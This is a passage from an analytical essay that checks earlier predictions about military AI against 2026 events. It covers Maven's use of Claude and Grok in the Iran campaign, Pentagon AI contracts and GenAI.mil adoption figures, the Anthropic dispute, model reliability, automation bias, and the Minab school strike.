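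Other accounts of the same campaign credit different software:

| Date in 2026 | Account | Result | AI credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Washington Post, quoted by Reece and The News | 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Maven with Claude |
| May 14 | Stanley, in testimony to Congress | More than 13,000 targets struck | Maven and a Pentagon data platform |
| June 15 | Stanley, in the lawsuit | 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Maven's "frontier workflows" and Grok |
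| August 18 | Kane and Chaudhry | Roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Maven with Claude |
| September 22 | Stanley, at a conference covered by Harper | 13,000 targets in 38 days | Maven |

Stanley (2026) gave his May testimony, *Written Statement for the Record*, only a month before the declaration. He described Maven's part in the campaign at length but did not name Grok, Claude or any other language model. He also gave two very different measures of Maven's speed, writing in one paragraph that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and in another that it had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting "from weeks to hours." These may refer to different stages of the work, but he didn't explain which.

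The dates make Grok's role harder to determine. C4ISRNET places the 96 hours at the start of the war, although Stanley's sentence, as quoted, doesn't specify which four days he meant. According to the Post, Maven ran on Claude in those first days. Michael has said "we were single-threaded on one vendor." Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon did not increase the number of AI companies authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight until May 1, more than three weeks after the 38 days ended. CSIS also writes that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language model "to date" and that it was unclear whether any rival's model would become available there.

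Perhaps Grok was already working on a less secret network, or the four days came later in the conflict. Or Stanley may have been using a result from Maven as a whole to illustrate the value of a model that was added partway through. An AFP report, published by Space War as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, describes Maven as "initially powered by" Claude, with Grok now in use. That is consistent with more than one of these explanations, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine which is right.

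The government had reasons to emphasize Grok, since it wanted to protect xAI's power supply and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Stanley made his statement under oath, so he is unlikely to have invented it outright. But the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the court shouldn't review the government's reasons for seeking dismissal, so nobody had to test the claim about Grok. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, reports that the court refused to dismiss the case.

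### What the language model added

Even if every number above is right, it is unclear how much of the gain came from a language model, because Maven also includes computer vision and a lot of ordinary software for combining data.

The only separate estimate of language models' effect comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson quotes in her book *Project Maven*. According to CSIS, the official said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Nobody outside the government has checked this, and the official's agency produced Maven's computer vision models.

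Computer vision alone could have supported the first day's pace of strikes, by the official's numbers. If staffs could handle about 100 targets a day before Maven, as the tenfold comparison by CSIS implies, computer vision would raise that to 1,000 and adding language models would raise it to 5,000. Kane and Chaudhry cite the same book for a figure of 5,000 targets in a day. American forces struck about 1,000 on the first day and far fewer on an average day after that. Aircraft, munitions and suitable targets may well have limited the number of strikes more than the speed of planning did. If so, the number of strikes is weak evidence of how much the language model contributed.

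In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The military began adding Claude to Maven only in late 2024, so most of that hundredfold reduction in staff can't have come from Claude.

Much of the saving may not have come from AI. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data. Taken literally, this means software that only put all the data on one screen could let them do about 33 times as much analysis. Stanley has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

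These figures don't measure how many weapons hit their targets, or how many targets were what analysts believed them to be. A count of targets struck includes mistakes as well as successes. On the first day, for example, a strike on a school in Minab killed at least 175 people, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

### Operation orders, and the verdict on military use

Models now do some of the work that comes just before an operation order. A military staff usually prepares several courses of action, the commander picks one, and the staff writes it up as an order. The Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026) quotes Stanley's declaration, which lists "military planning workflows" and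 "report synthesis and generation" among the functions that xAI's government model supports.

Neither account mentions operation orders. At least one officer has probably used a chatbot to draft part of one, but Kendall's standard was whether the military could rely on such tools. A tool whose orders an officer has to check line by line wouldn't meet that standard. His caution about this task may still be justified in late 2026, more than three years after he expressed it.

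The broader claim that language models have little military use proved wrong. The Pentagon put a language model into its main targeting system and used it to plan a large air campaign. It also used language models for targeting and sorting intelligence, two jobs that Kendall had associated with other kinds of AI. Kendall, Martell and Holliday never made the claim in that broad form, so its failure counts against anyone who took "limited utility" as a lasting judgment, not against them.

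Officials and companies with something to gain supplied most of the evidence, and Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the Iran campaign. The best reason to believe that the model was useful is that the military used Claude in the war even though the government had come to dislike Anthropic and the president had ordered agencies to stop using the model within six months. One person told the Post that commanders had become so dependent on the system that the administration would use its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, according to the text on skybrian-links.

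The difficulty of replacing Claude probably doesn't fully explain why the Pentagon kept using it. Installing a different model on a classified network takes a lot of work, as Michael said, and nobody wants to change software in the middle of a war. But Maven had worked for years without Claude, so if the language model had added little, commanders could probably have turned it off and kept the map, the vision models and the merged data.

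The size of the benefit is still unknown. The Pentagon could measure it by having two similar staffs work through the same targeting problem in Maven, one with the language model and one without, and comparing their errors as well as their speed. It doesn't appear to have published such a test.

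## The claim that government would adopt AI slowly

Several skeptics thought that AI would take much longer to spread through large organizations than companies took to invent it, however good the models became. For example, a language model could help plan an air campaign and still not be used in most of the work of the Defense Department, which has roughly 3.5 million people.

The skeptics used "adoption" to mean several different things, so the same facts can seem to prove them right or wrong depending on which meaning is applied. The Pentagon buys a model when it signs a contract with the developer. It provides access when employees can open the model on a work computer. Use begins when they ask the model for something. Integration comes last, when an office changes how it does a job around the model, for example by dropping a review step or moving people to other work. An employee with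 access can start using the model within a minute, but an office that uses it may need years to integrate it.

### What the skeptics wrote about pace

Horowitz described the obstacles while he still worked at the Pentagon. In June 2023, Defense One reported his view that AI needs data cleaned and labeled for the question at hand. He said that work was hard because the department's data systems "were designed to be independent from each other."

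Two years later, Horowitz returned to the subject with Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that many large organizations, including the Pentagon, had "impressive pilot results that refuse to scale." They wanted the Pentagon to move faster. Their immediate worry was its recent transfer of its AI office from the senior leadership to the research and engineering branch, which they said would "undoubtedly create new bureaucratic barriers."

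Plumb and Horowitz also described a successful program in which operators, engineers and senior leaders worked together to modernize the Pentagon's regional command centers. The Pentagon had a basic working version after 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. They credited the program's success to changing procedures along with the technology.

In September 2025 Horowitz and Kahn used history to argue that new technologies spread slowly through organizations. Benjamin Franklin proved that lightning was electricity in 1752 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes had no outlets until many years later. The modern combustion engine dates from 1876, decades before cars became common, and Ford first dominated the car market because of its production methods, not its engines. In their view, an invention changes little until many other people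 build things around it, and the country that invents it may not gain the most.

Horowitz and Kahn also cited the high failure rates of AI projects. By some estimates, more than 80 percent deliver no results, and industry surveys found that 88 percent of pilots never reach production. The research firm Gartner projected that organizations would scrap 40 percent of their AI agent deployments by 2027. It is too early to check that forecast.

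These rates are weaker evidence of slow adoption than they seem, because the number of successes also depends on the number of attempts. A company that runs ten pilots and keeps 12 percent of them ends up with about one. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents by April 2026. If they abandoned 88 percent of those, 12,000 would remain.

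Plummer, unlike Horowitz, approved of a slow pace. In December 2025 he wrote that one might call the Pentagon's approach "slow and steady," that bureaucratic inertia was probably the main cause, and that this might be all that was saving the Pentagon "from its own enthusiasm." In the 1950s, for example, the Army reorganized around tactical nuclear weapons, then found that its new battle groups were too small for long fights. In the early 2000s it began redesigning its forces around unmanned systems, but the systems never matured and the effort cost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer was less cautious about using AI for data analysis and office work.

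In June 2023, Holliday expected the Pentagon to develop language models jointly with companies such as Microsoft and to train them on its own data. He said it would have them in "months to years" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon planning joint development efforts for ‘multimodal’ generative AI*, 2023).

### Large contracts with little money in them

The Pentagon studied generative AI for almost 18 months before it signed its best-known contracts. A task force formed in mid-2023 endorsed the technology in December 2024, with many precautions, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). That fall, the Marine Corps had told its members to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use."

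In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may pay under a contract. The amount it has legally committed, called an obligation, can be far smaller.

The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI's award. Breaking Defense contrasted the project, which was due to finish in about a year, with the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which run for many years and guarantee only a small part of their advertised totals. But the award turned out much like those contracts. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had committed 1 percent of the ceiling, extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its value by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record. HigherGov's *Other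 Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* shows the same initial commitment to Anthropic, and HigherGov also reports it for Google, but those two records date from August 2025 and don't cover later spending.

The Pentagon may also have paid these companies through other contracts. Contracts across the whole government show the same gap on a larger scale. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, collected federal contracts whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence of any kind:

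| Period in which contracts took effect | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The Defense Department accounts for almost 99 percent of the potential value in the last period. The share of money committed has fallen because ceilings grew even faster than commitments. Commitments rose about sevenfold, from roughly $34 million a month in the previous period (about 20 months) to $240 million a month in the last (about 30 months). That is hard to call slow, although Denford and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the government was in an "experimental phase," largely because most vendors had only one or two contracts.

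In August 2025 Plumb and Horowitz wrote that the Pentagon "remains stuck in experimentation mode" in its contracts with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. That description is rated "held" because the agreements were for prototypes, and the government had committed about 1 percent of the advertised money to the three companies with available records.

Low spending doesn't prove low use, however, because the companies charged the government almost nothing for their models. In August 2025, GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). The following month, it announced that Grok would be available for 42 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). Horowitz and Kahn urged the government to take advantage of these offers while they lasted.

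### The Anthropic dispute and the eight companies

At the start of 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's contracts barred using its models for mass surveillance or in lethal autonomous weapons, which can decide to attack without human intervention. Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow their use for "any lawful purpose".

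Anthropic refused. At the end of February the Pentagon canceled its contract and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, according to another Fortune (2026) report. Fortune put the lost contract at $200 million, but that was its ceiling, and the last available record shows just under $2 million committed.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. In August a federal judge in California called its actions "illegal and baseless," according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals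 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

The government was slow to remove Claude. The six-month phase-out ran until about the end of August, long after the strikes on Iran. As late as May, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newer Mythos model despite the ban, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

The dispute probably sped up the search for other suppliers. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as an expansion from one company to eight.

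That makes the change sound larger and more sudden than it was. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reported that xAI and OpenAI had already made deals for classified work in February. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly supply computing infrastructure. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released any model. She also complained that the Pentagon had disclosed none of the agreements' terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use" (Warren 2026).

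A signed agreement doesn't mean that anyone can use the model, either. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense on the day of the announcement that some companies were still finalizing details, and the department gave no date when their models would be available. In late September, James Mazol was still saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to secret and top-secret networks, according to Harper. At least one new model was probably available by then, since Stanley's June declaration described Grok in use in Maven.

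Live in the Future's *Anthropic Was the Only AI on the Pentagon's Classified Networks* reports that the Pentagon has cut the time needed to bring a new company onto its classified networks from 18 months or more to less than three months. If so, the department has removed a large obstacle to adoption, but the figure needs confirmation from a better-known source.

### What happened to the Pentagon's own models

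Holliday correctly predicted that the Pentagon would have its own language models within months or years. The Army started developing a chatbot called CamoGPT in the fall of 2023, a few months after he spoke, and released it the next spring. At one point it had 75,000 users, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. The Air Force built one too. Mazol later called such tools "homebrew, bespoke models."

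Commercial models then overtook them. In July 2025 CDAO called its policy "a commercial-first approach," and an article hosted by George Washington University reports that the office would focus on closer relationships with major AI companies to deliver their models quickly. By the fall of 2026, the Pentagon's main portal offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI to the whole workforce.

The Pentagon kept its data secure by running commercial models in an environment it had approved for sensitive but unclassified data, so it didn't need to train its own models to do so. It can get answers about military subjects by giving a commercial model the relevant documents with each question. Training a competitive model would have required the slow data labeling that both Holliday and Horowitz described, while companies were releasing better models every few months. Holliday's expectation is rated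 "held in part" because in-house models did arrive but never became the Pentagon's main ones.

### From 80,000 users to two million

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure website that gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. More than three million people were eligible. Google's Gemini was available first, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow.

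The best-known figures on use come from Emil Michael, who said at a Hudson Institute event in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December (Rogelberg 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). The 1,775 percent increase in the headline means there were almost 19 times as many users. The 1.5 million users are about 43 percent of the Pentagon's workforce of 3.5 million.

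Other accounts use different definitions of a user. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, describes the 1.5 million as daily users. The War Department's announcement of the eight agreements, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, had counted everyone who "used the platform" in its first five months. (The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Harper, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, give later figures.

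| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January or December 2025 | 80,000 | People using generative AI | Harper; Rogelberg |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | People who had ever used GenAI.mil | War Department |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI, or "daily users" | Rogelberg; Constantin |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil | Kelley |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who had ever used GenAI.mil | Harper |
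| September 2026 | About 500,000 | People using it "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael dated the starting figure of 80,000 to December 2025, but Mazol said that it described the department when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. If Mazol is right, the growth took 17 months instead of six. The figure also seems low for December, since CamoGPT alone once had 75,000 users and other offices had their own tools.

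The word "daily" is almost certainly a mistake. If 1.5 million people had used GenAI.mil every day in June, two-thirds of them would have stopped using it regularly by September, when Mazol counted about 500,000 regular users. The 1.5 million were more likely people who had tried it at least once. Regular users would then be about 14 percent of the workforce.

The Pentagon's May announcement also suggests light use in the early months. It reported "tens of millions of prompts," a prompt being one request to a model. If that means 20 to 90 million, the 1.3 million users averaged 15 to 69 prompts each over five months. Live in the Future concluded that most people had logged in once and never returned. That is possible, but the average doesn't prove it, because a few heavy users and many one-time visitors could produce the same average as everyone sending a prompt every week or two.

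Use probably grew over the summer. If half a million people each sent five prompts every working day, they would send about 50 million a month, possibly as many as GenAI.mil received in its first five months. If use did not grow that much, Mazol's "power users" must be sending only a prompt or two a day.

The two September totals conflict, because the number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the site. Mazol may have been repeating the July figure. ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31 and could have attracted several hundred thousand new users. Alternatively, the weekly figure may count a person twice for using two models. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have explained the difference.

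Even by the lowest of these numbers, access and use grew quickly. A portal that half a million people open almost every day, nine months after its launch, is a success by the standards of government software. Plumb and Horowitz's warning about the AI office was therefore wrong about access and use. The office joined Michael's research branch in August 2025, and within four months that branch had opened GenAI.mil to the whole department. Any new barriers the move created weren't large enough to keep people from getting the tools.

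Plummer published his description of a "slow and steady" Pentagon 13 days after GenAI.mil opened. The description was already wrong about access to AI, although he noted in the same essay that language models "currently proliferate" in the department. It was accurate about his main subject, the design of the armed forces, because the services had not reorganized around AI. His description is rated "held in part."

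### The 30-day rule and the missed deadline

A January 2026 strategy required the Pentagon to adopt new frontier AI models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that could waive many of the department's own rules on testing, contracting and hiring. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the 30-day requirement, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This was a large change for the Pentagon, which had earlier taken almost 18 months to decide whether it wanted generative AI at all.

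The delay in adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil suggests that the rule will be hard to follow. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) described the plan as of June. ChatGPT arrived about eight weeks later, nearly nine months after officials had said it would follow soon. Adding a company's first model takes more work than updating it, so the next versions may come faster. But the Pentagon needed far more than 30 days even though the website was unclassified, the supplier was eager and political support was strong.

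The strategy also set a July deadline for demonstrating several high-priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed it and made no statement about the projects' status. These demonstrations would have been better evidence of integration than any user count, because small teams were supposed to adapt AI to military work under nearly realistic conditions. A delay of a few weeks would be normal for a defense program, but without a statement from the Pentagon, outsiders cannot tell a short delay from a serious problem.

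Some integration is under way. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins 2026) describes a special team that visits units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to build the portal into their routines, as one would expect early in the process. In September, according to Harper, Stanley said the department was studying how to change its approach to integrating agents. He also worried about computing power, saying "We don't have the capacity," and wanted the department to match the size of each model to its task. His concern fits Horowitz and Kahn's warning that the government was short of the hardware and data systems AI requires.

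There is very little evidence about the quality of the work. The Pentagon's favorite example is the reports it must write for Congress. Michael said that AI could draft one in five hours instead of 200. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can." Rogelberg notes that nobody has shown whether the results are any good. Warren objected that the Pentagon's May announcement cited only how much AI was used as proof of success.

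Congress required about 1,400 of these reports in 2020. If each one used to take 200 hours and now takes five, and the reports are just as good, the Pentagon saves 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time employees. That is useful, but it is less than one person in 20,000 at the Pentagon. A 40-fold improvement at one task hardly changes an organization of this size. To gain much more, the Pentagon would have to find thousands of such tasks and change how people do each of them.

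### How fast adoption and slow diffusion can both be true

Horowitz and Kahn's analogies fit integration much better than access. Bringing electricity to a house required building power plants and running wires, whereas a Pentagon employee could use Gemini by opening a website on a computer already on the desk. One approved system could serve three million people, so there was no reason for access to take decades.

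Integration still depends on slower changes within each office. A logistics office might use a language model to write its weekly summary in minutes, but if its supply records are in three incompatible databases, somebody still has to copy the numbers by hand. To gain more, the office would need to connect the databases, decide which errors it can tolerate, train its staff and perhaps remove a layer of review. Each change needs approval from a different person, and a better model doesn't speed up those approvals much. Unlike electricity, though, AI may soon do a large part of the technical work of its own adoption, through agents.

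The diffusion argument is too vague to score because Horowitz and Kahn gave no rate at which AI should spread. They suggested that competition over AI was likely to last a generation, which can't be judged for many years. More than a few government employees were using language models a year after the essay, but the Pentagon is still struggling to turn that use into better results, so whether the essay has been right so far depends on whether it meant slow use or slow results.

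### How much political orders explain

The analogies also leave out the Pentagon's hierarchy, which lets a few officials decide for everyone. Millions of households and firms each decided when to install electricity, and they could wait until the price fell or their neighbors had tried it. In 2026 the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force made GenAI.mil their preferred AI system. Constantin reports that Michael blamed low early use partly on confusion among employees, and that use rose after the Pentagon issued clearer directives.

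The timing suggests that orders played a large role in adoption. By December 2025, ChatGPT had been public for three years, but only about 80,000 people in the department were using such tools at work, if Michael's number is right. Then the Pentagon opened a portal to everyone, its leaders told people to use it, and more than a million did so within five months. The models did not improve enough in those months to explain the increase.

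However, much of the effect could have come from access alone. Many employees had probably used chatbots at home and would have used one at work as soon as the Pentagon allowed it. In that case, the order that lifted the prohibition mattered more than the speeches and directives. The best evidence for this explanation is the half-million people who return almost every day. A commander can make soldiers log in once, but few would keep opening a program for months if they didn't find it useful.

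Orders seem to have done much less for integration. Hegseth set a July deadline for demonstrations, but the projects missed it. Pressure from above may even make progress harder to see, because officials who have to show that adoption is rising will report the number that rises most easily, such as the count of people who have ever logged in, which can only go up.

A government can also order its employees to stop using a technology, as one did with Claude. Horowitz and Kahn had no reason to expect this from the history of electricity or the combustion engine.

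## Warnings about reliability and human judgment in war

Plummer and Lindsay both expected the Pentagon to use AI. Plummer doubted that it would work well enough in combat to justify redesigning the armed forces around it, while Lindsay doubted that it could ever take over deciding what is worth doing in war. The 2026 campaign against Iran tested Plummer's argument fairly directly but Lindsay's only in part.

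### Plummer on brittle systems

In December 2025, Plummer described AI models as brittle, meaning they can fail badly when conditions change. He wrote that language models hallucinate "with shocking levels of self-confidence" and that simple camouflage can defeat computer vision. In one test, marines in a cardboard box advanced on an autonomous weapon undetected by its sensors. A vision model learns which visual patterns go with the label "person," and a moving box has few of them, whereas a human guard would find a moving box suspicious even without having seen one.

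Plummer also worried about data. Autonomous systems need accurate sensors and clean information, but combat data is often messy or missing, and the enemy works hard to deceive sensors. He therefore didn't accept AI's success in business, where a failure means lost time or money, as evidence that it was ready for war.

He was less worried about intelligence analysis and office work, but intelligence analysis is hard to separate from combat in practice. Summarizing intelligence reports is office work, but an officer can use the summary to choose a target, and Maven puts both steps in one program.

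### What the error rates measure

How often a model hallucinates depends heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The models invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time when asked about things that don't exist.

Those figures are weak evidence about targeting in 2026, because companies have since replaced the models and the short questions tested what a model remembers from training. An analyst using Maven usually gives the model documents to work from, so the model is more likely to misread a report or leave one out than to misremember a fact. Newer models still make confident errors, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's tests.

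A commander needs to know a model's error rate on a specific task, such as how often its summaries omit a report that contradicts the others. Few researchers study anything like this. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that the number of benchmarking studies of language models grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025, but only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biological threats. CSIS wants the Pentagon to test models the way it would judge junior staff officers, by whether they understand a commander's intent and can cope with ambiguity.

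In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported that an Anthropic official worried most that the company had not validated Claude for compiling targeting lists. The company also couldn't see how the military was using the model.

### Automation bias

The usual safeguard against unreliable software is to have a person check its output, but this helps only if that person is prepared to disagree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is good reason not to. Martell's 2023 warning about fluent language was a version of this concern. Kane and Chaudhry think language models increase the risk in targeting because the models present articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets.

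Recent research supports the concern. Washington Technology describes a January 2026 study in which researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender." In a Princeton paper from February, a popular chatbot's default way of talking to people made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Neither study, as described, involved officers choosing targets. Trained officers may be more careful than ordinary users, but they work under more time pressure.

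Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a staff processes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. Then:

wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

More accurate software can lead to more wrong strikes if reviewers trust it too much. Suppose a campaign has 13,000 targets, about as many as the Iran campaign, and the software has a 1 percent error rate. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, 13 wrong strikes remain. If better software halves the error rate, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 60 percent, the number doubles to 26. These rates are invented, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published real ones.

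The number of wrong strikes also grows with the number of targets. A staff that makes half as many mistakes per target but strikes ten times as many targets will make five times as many mistakes.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented targeting error of 2026 was the American strike on the elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. Death counts range from the UN's 157 to Iranian state media's 182. American intelligence had listed the building as part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

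A July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), which relies on press reports, states that at least one analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. But the analyst entered the note in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times afterward, and nobody updated the database.

The software also contained warnings that the intelligence was old. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), senior commanders bypassed those warnings as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war. Two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency."

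AI's role is still in dispute. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who compile target lists. The military chose fixed sites like this one in advance and mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets," although it works with Maven to identify points of interest. But in October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

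These accounts can all be true. If the database listed the building as military, Maven could have recommended it without malfunctioning or hallucinating. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the speed of AI-assisted targeting left fewer opportunities to verify the faulty intelligence. The claim about speed is plausible but hard to prove, because the commanders had weeks to plan and had been warned.

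The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. CNN reported that the investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late October. CNN's sources also said that only a handful of officers could see the investigators' interview findings, even though these might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid similar mistakes. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) writes that the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

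### Unreliable but usable

Minab supports Plummer's warning about data, although he was thinking of jammed sensors and deliberate deception. In this case, the data had been wrong for years without any enemy action, because two computer systems didn't share information.

It also supports the best reply to Plummer, which is that people make mistakes too. Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this one. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Software that compared old images with new ones, or searched the internet, might have raised an alarm. A language model that could read the analyst's 2019 remark might have connected it with the target, which is the kind of work Maven's users want from such a model. But this benefit depends on someone linking the systems, running the check and acting on the result, and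 commanders who bypassed one warning might have bypassed this one too.

Whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate remains unproven without error rates for both people and machines on the same targets.

Plummer's description of AI as brittle is rated "held." He was describing the systems of December 2025, and no evidence since then suggests he was wrong. But Iran was not a full test of his argument, because he worried most about enemies skilled at deceiving sensors, and a war with China would probably involve far more jamming and deception.

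Some people went further and treated unreliability as a reason not to use the technology at all. Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (2024) reported that many critics thought generative AI too unreliable even for social media, "let alone military applications." The Navy's chief information officer had advised against commercial models for operational use, which can't be scored because it was advice. The critics' claim is rated "failed" because the Pentagon used an imperfect model in a major campaign and kept using it despite a dispute with the supplier. Its officials evidently judged that the speed was worth the errors, at least with people reviewing the output. That doesn't show they were right, and Minab is a reason to doubt that the review was good enough.

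Plummer never said that AI was unusable, so this failure doesn't count against him.

### The assurance gap

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, has adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability as its four pillars. Assurance is the testing and monitoring that show whether a system is reliable enough for its intended use. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions." Robustness in this sense is the opposite of the brittleness Plummer described.

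Kane and Chaudhry argue that the administration set this goal without providing the means to reach it. They write that the memorandum pushed agencies to deploy new models quickly but named no office responsible for assurance and directed no funds to that work.

They are right that the memorandum directs no specific sum to assurance, and it makes both a proposed AI test range and research on reliability depend on funds from Congress. But they are wrong that it assigned the work to nobody. Trump gave the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until October 3, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. He set the same deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI. White House officials review both documents before publication and agencies may classify parts of them, so the lack of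 a public version wouldn't prove that the agencies missed the deadline.

The published memorandum also doesn't contain the 30-day rule that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it. That rule comes from the Pentagon's January strategy. The memorandum tells agencies to make the best models available "without delay."

A narrower version of their criticism holds up. Even after a testing method is written, testing every new model from eight companies is permanent work that needs staff, computers and realistic data. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match its new list of suppliers. They also expect hasty testing to slow adoption eventually, because operators will stop using a model if nobody can tell them when it fails.

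*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, approves of treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation. Horowitz, the co-author of the *Foreign Affairs* essay on AGI, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He welcomes the rule that commanders remain accountable for how they use AI, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out.

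Better testing alone would not have saved the school in Minab. Testing can confirm that the software displays a warning correctly, but commanders still have to heed it.

### Prediction and judgment

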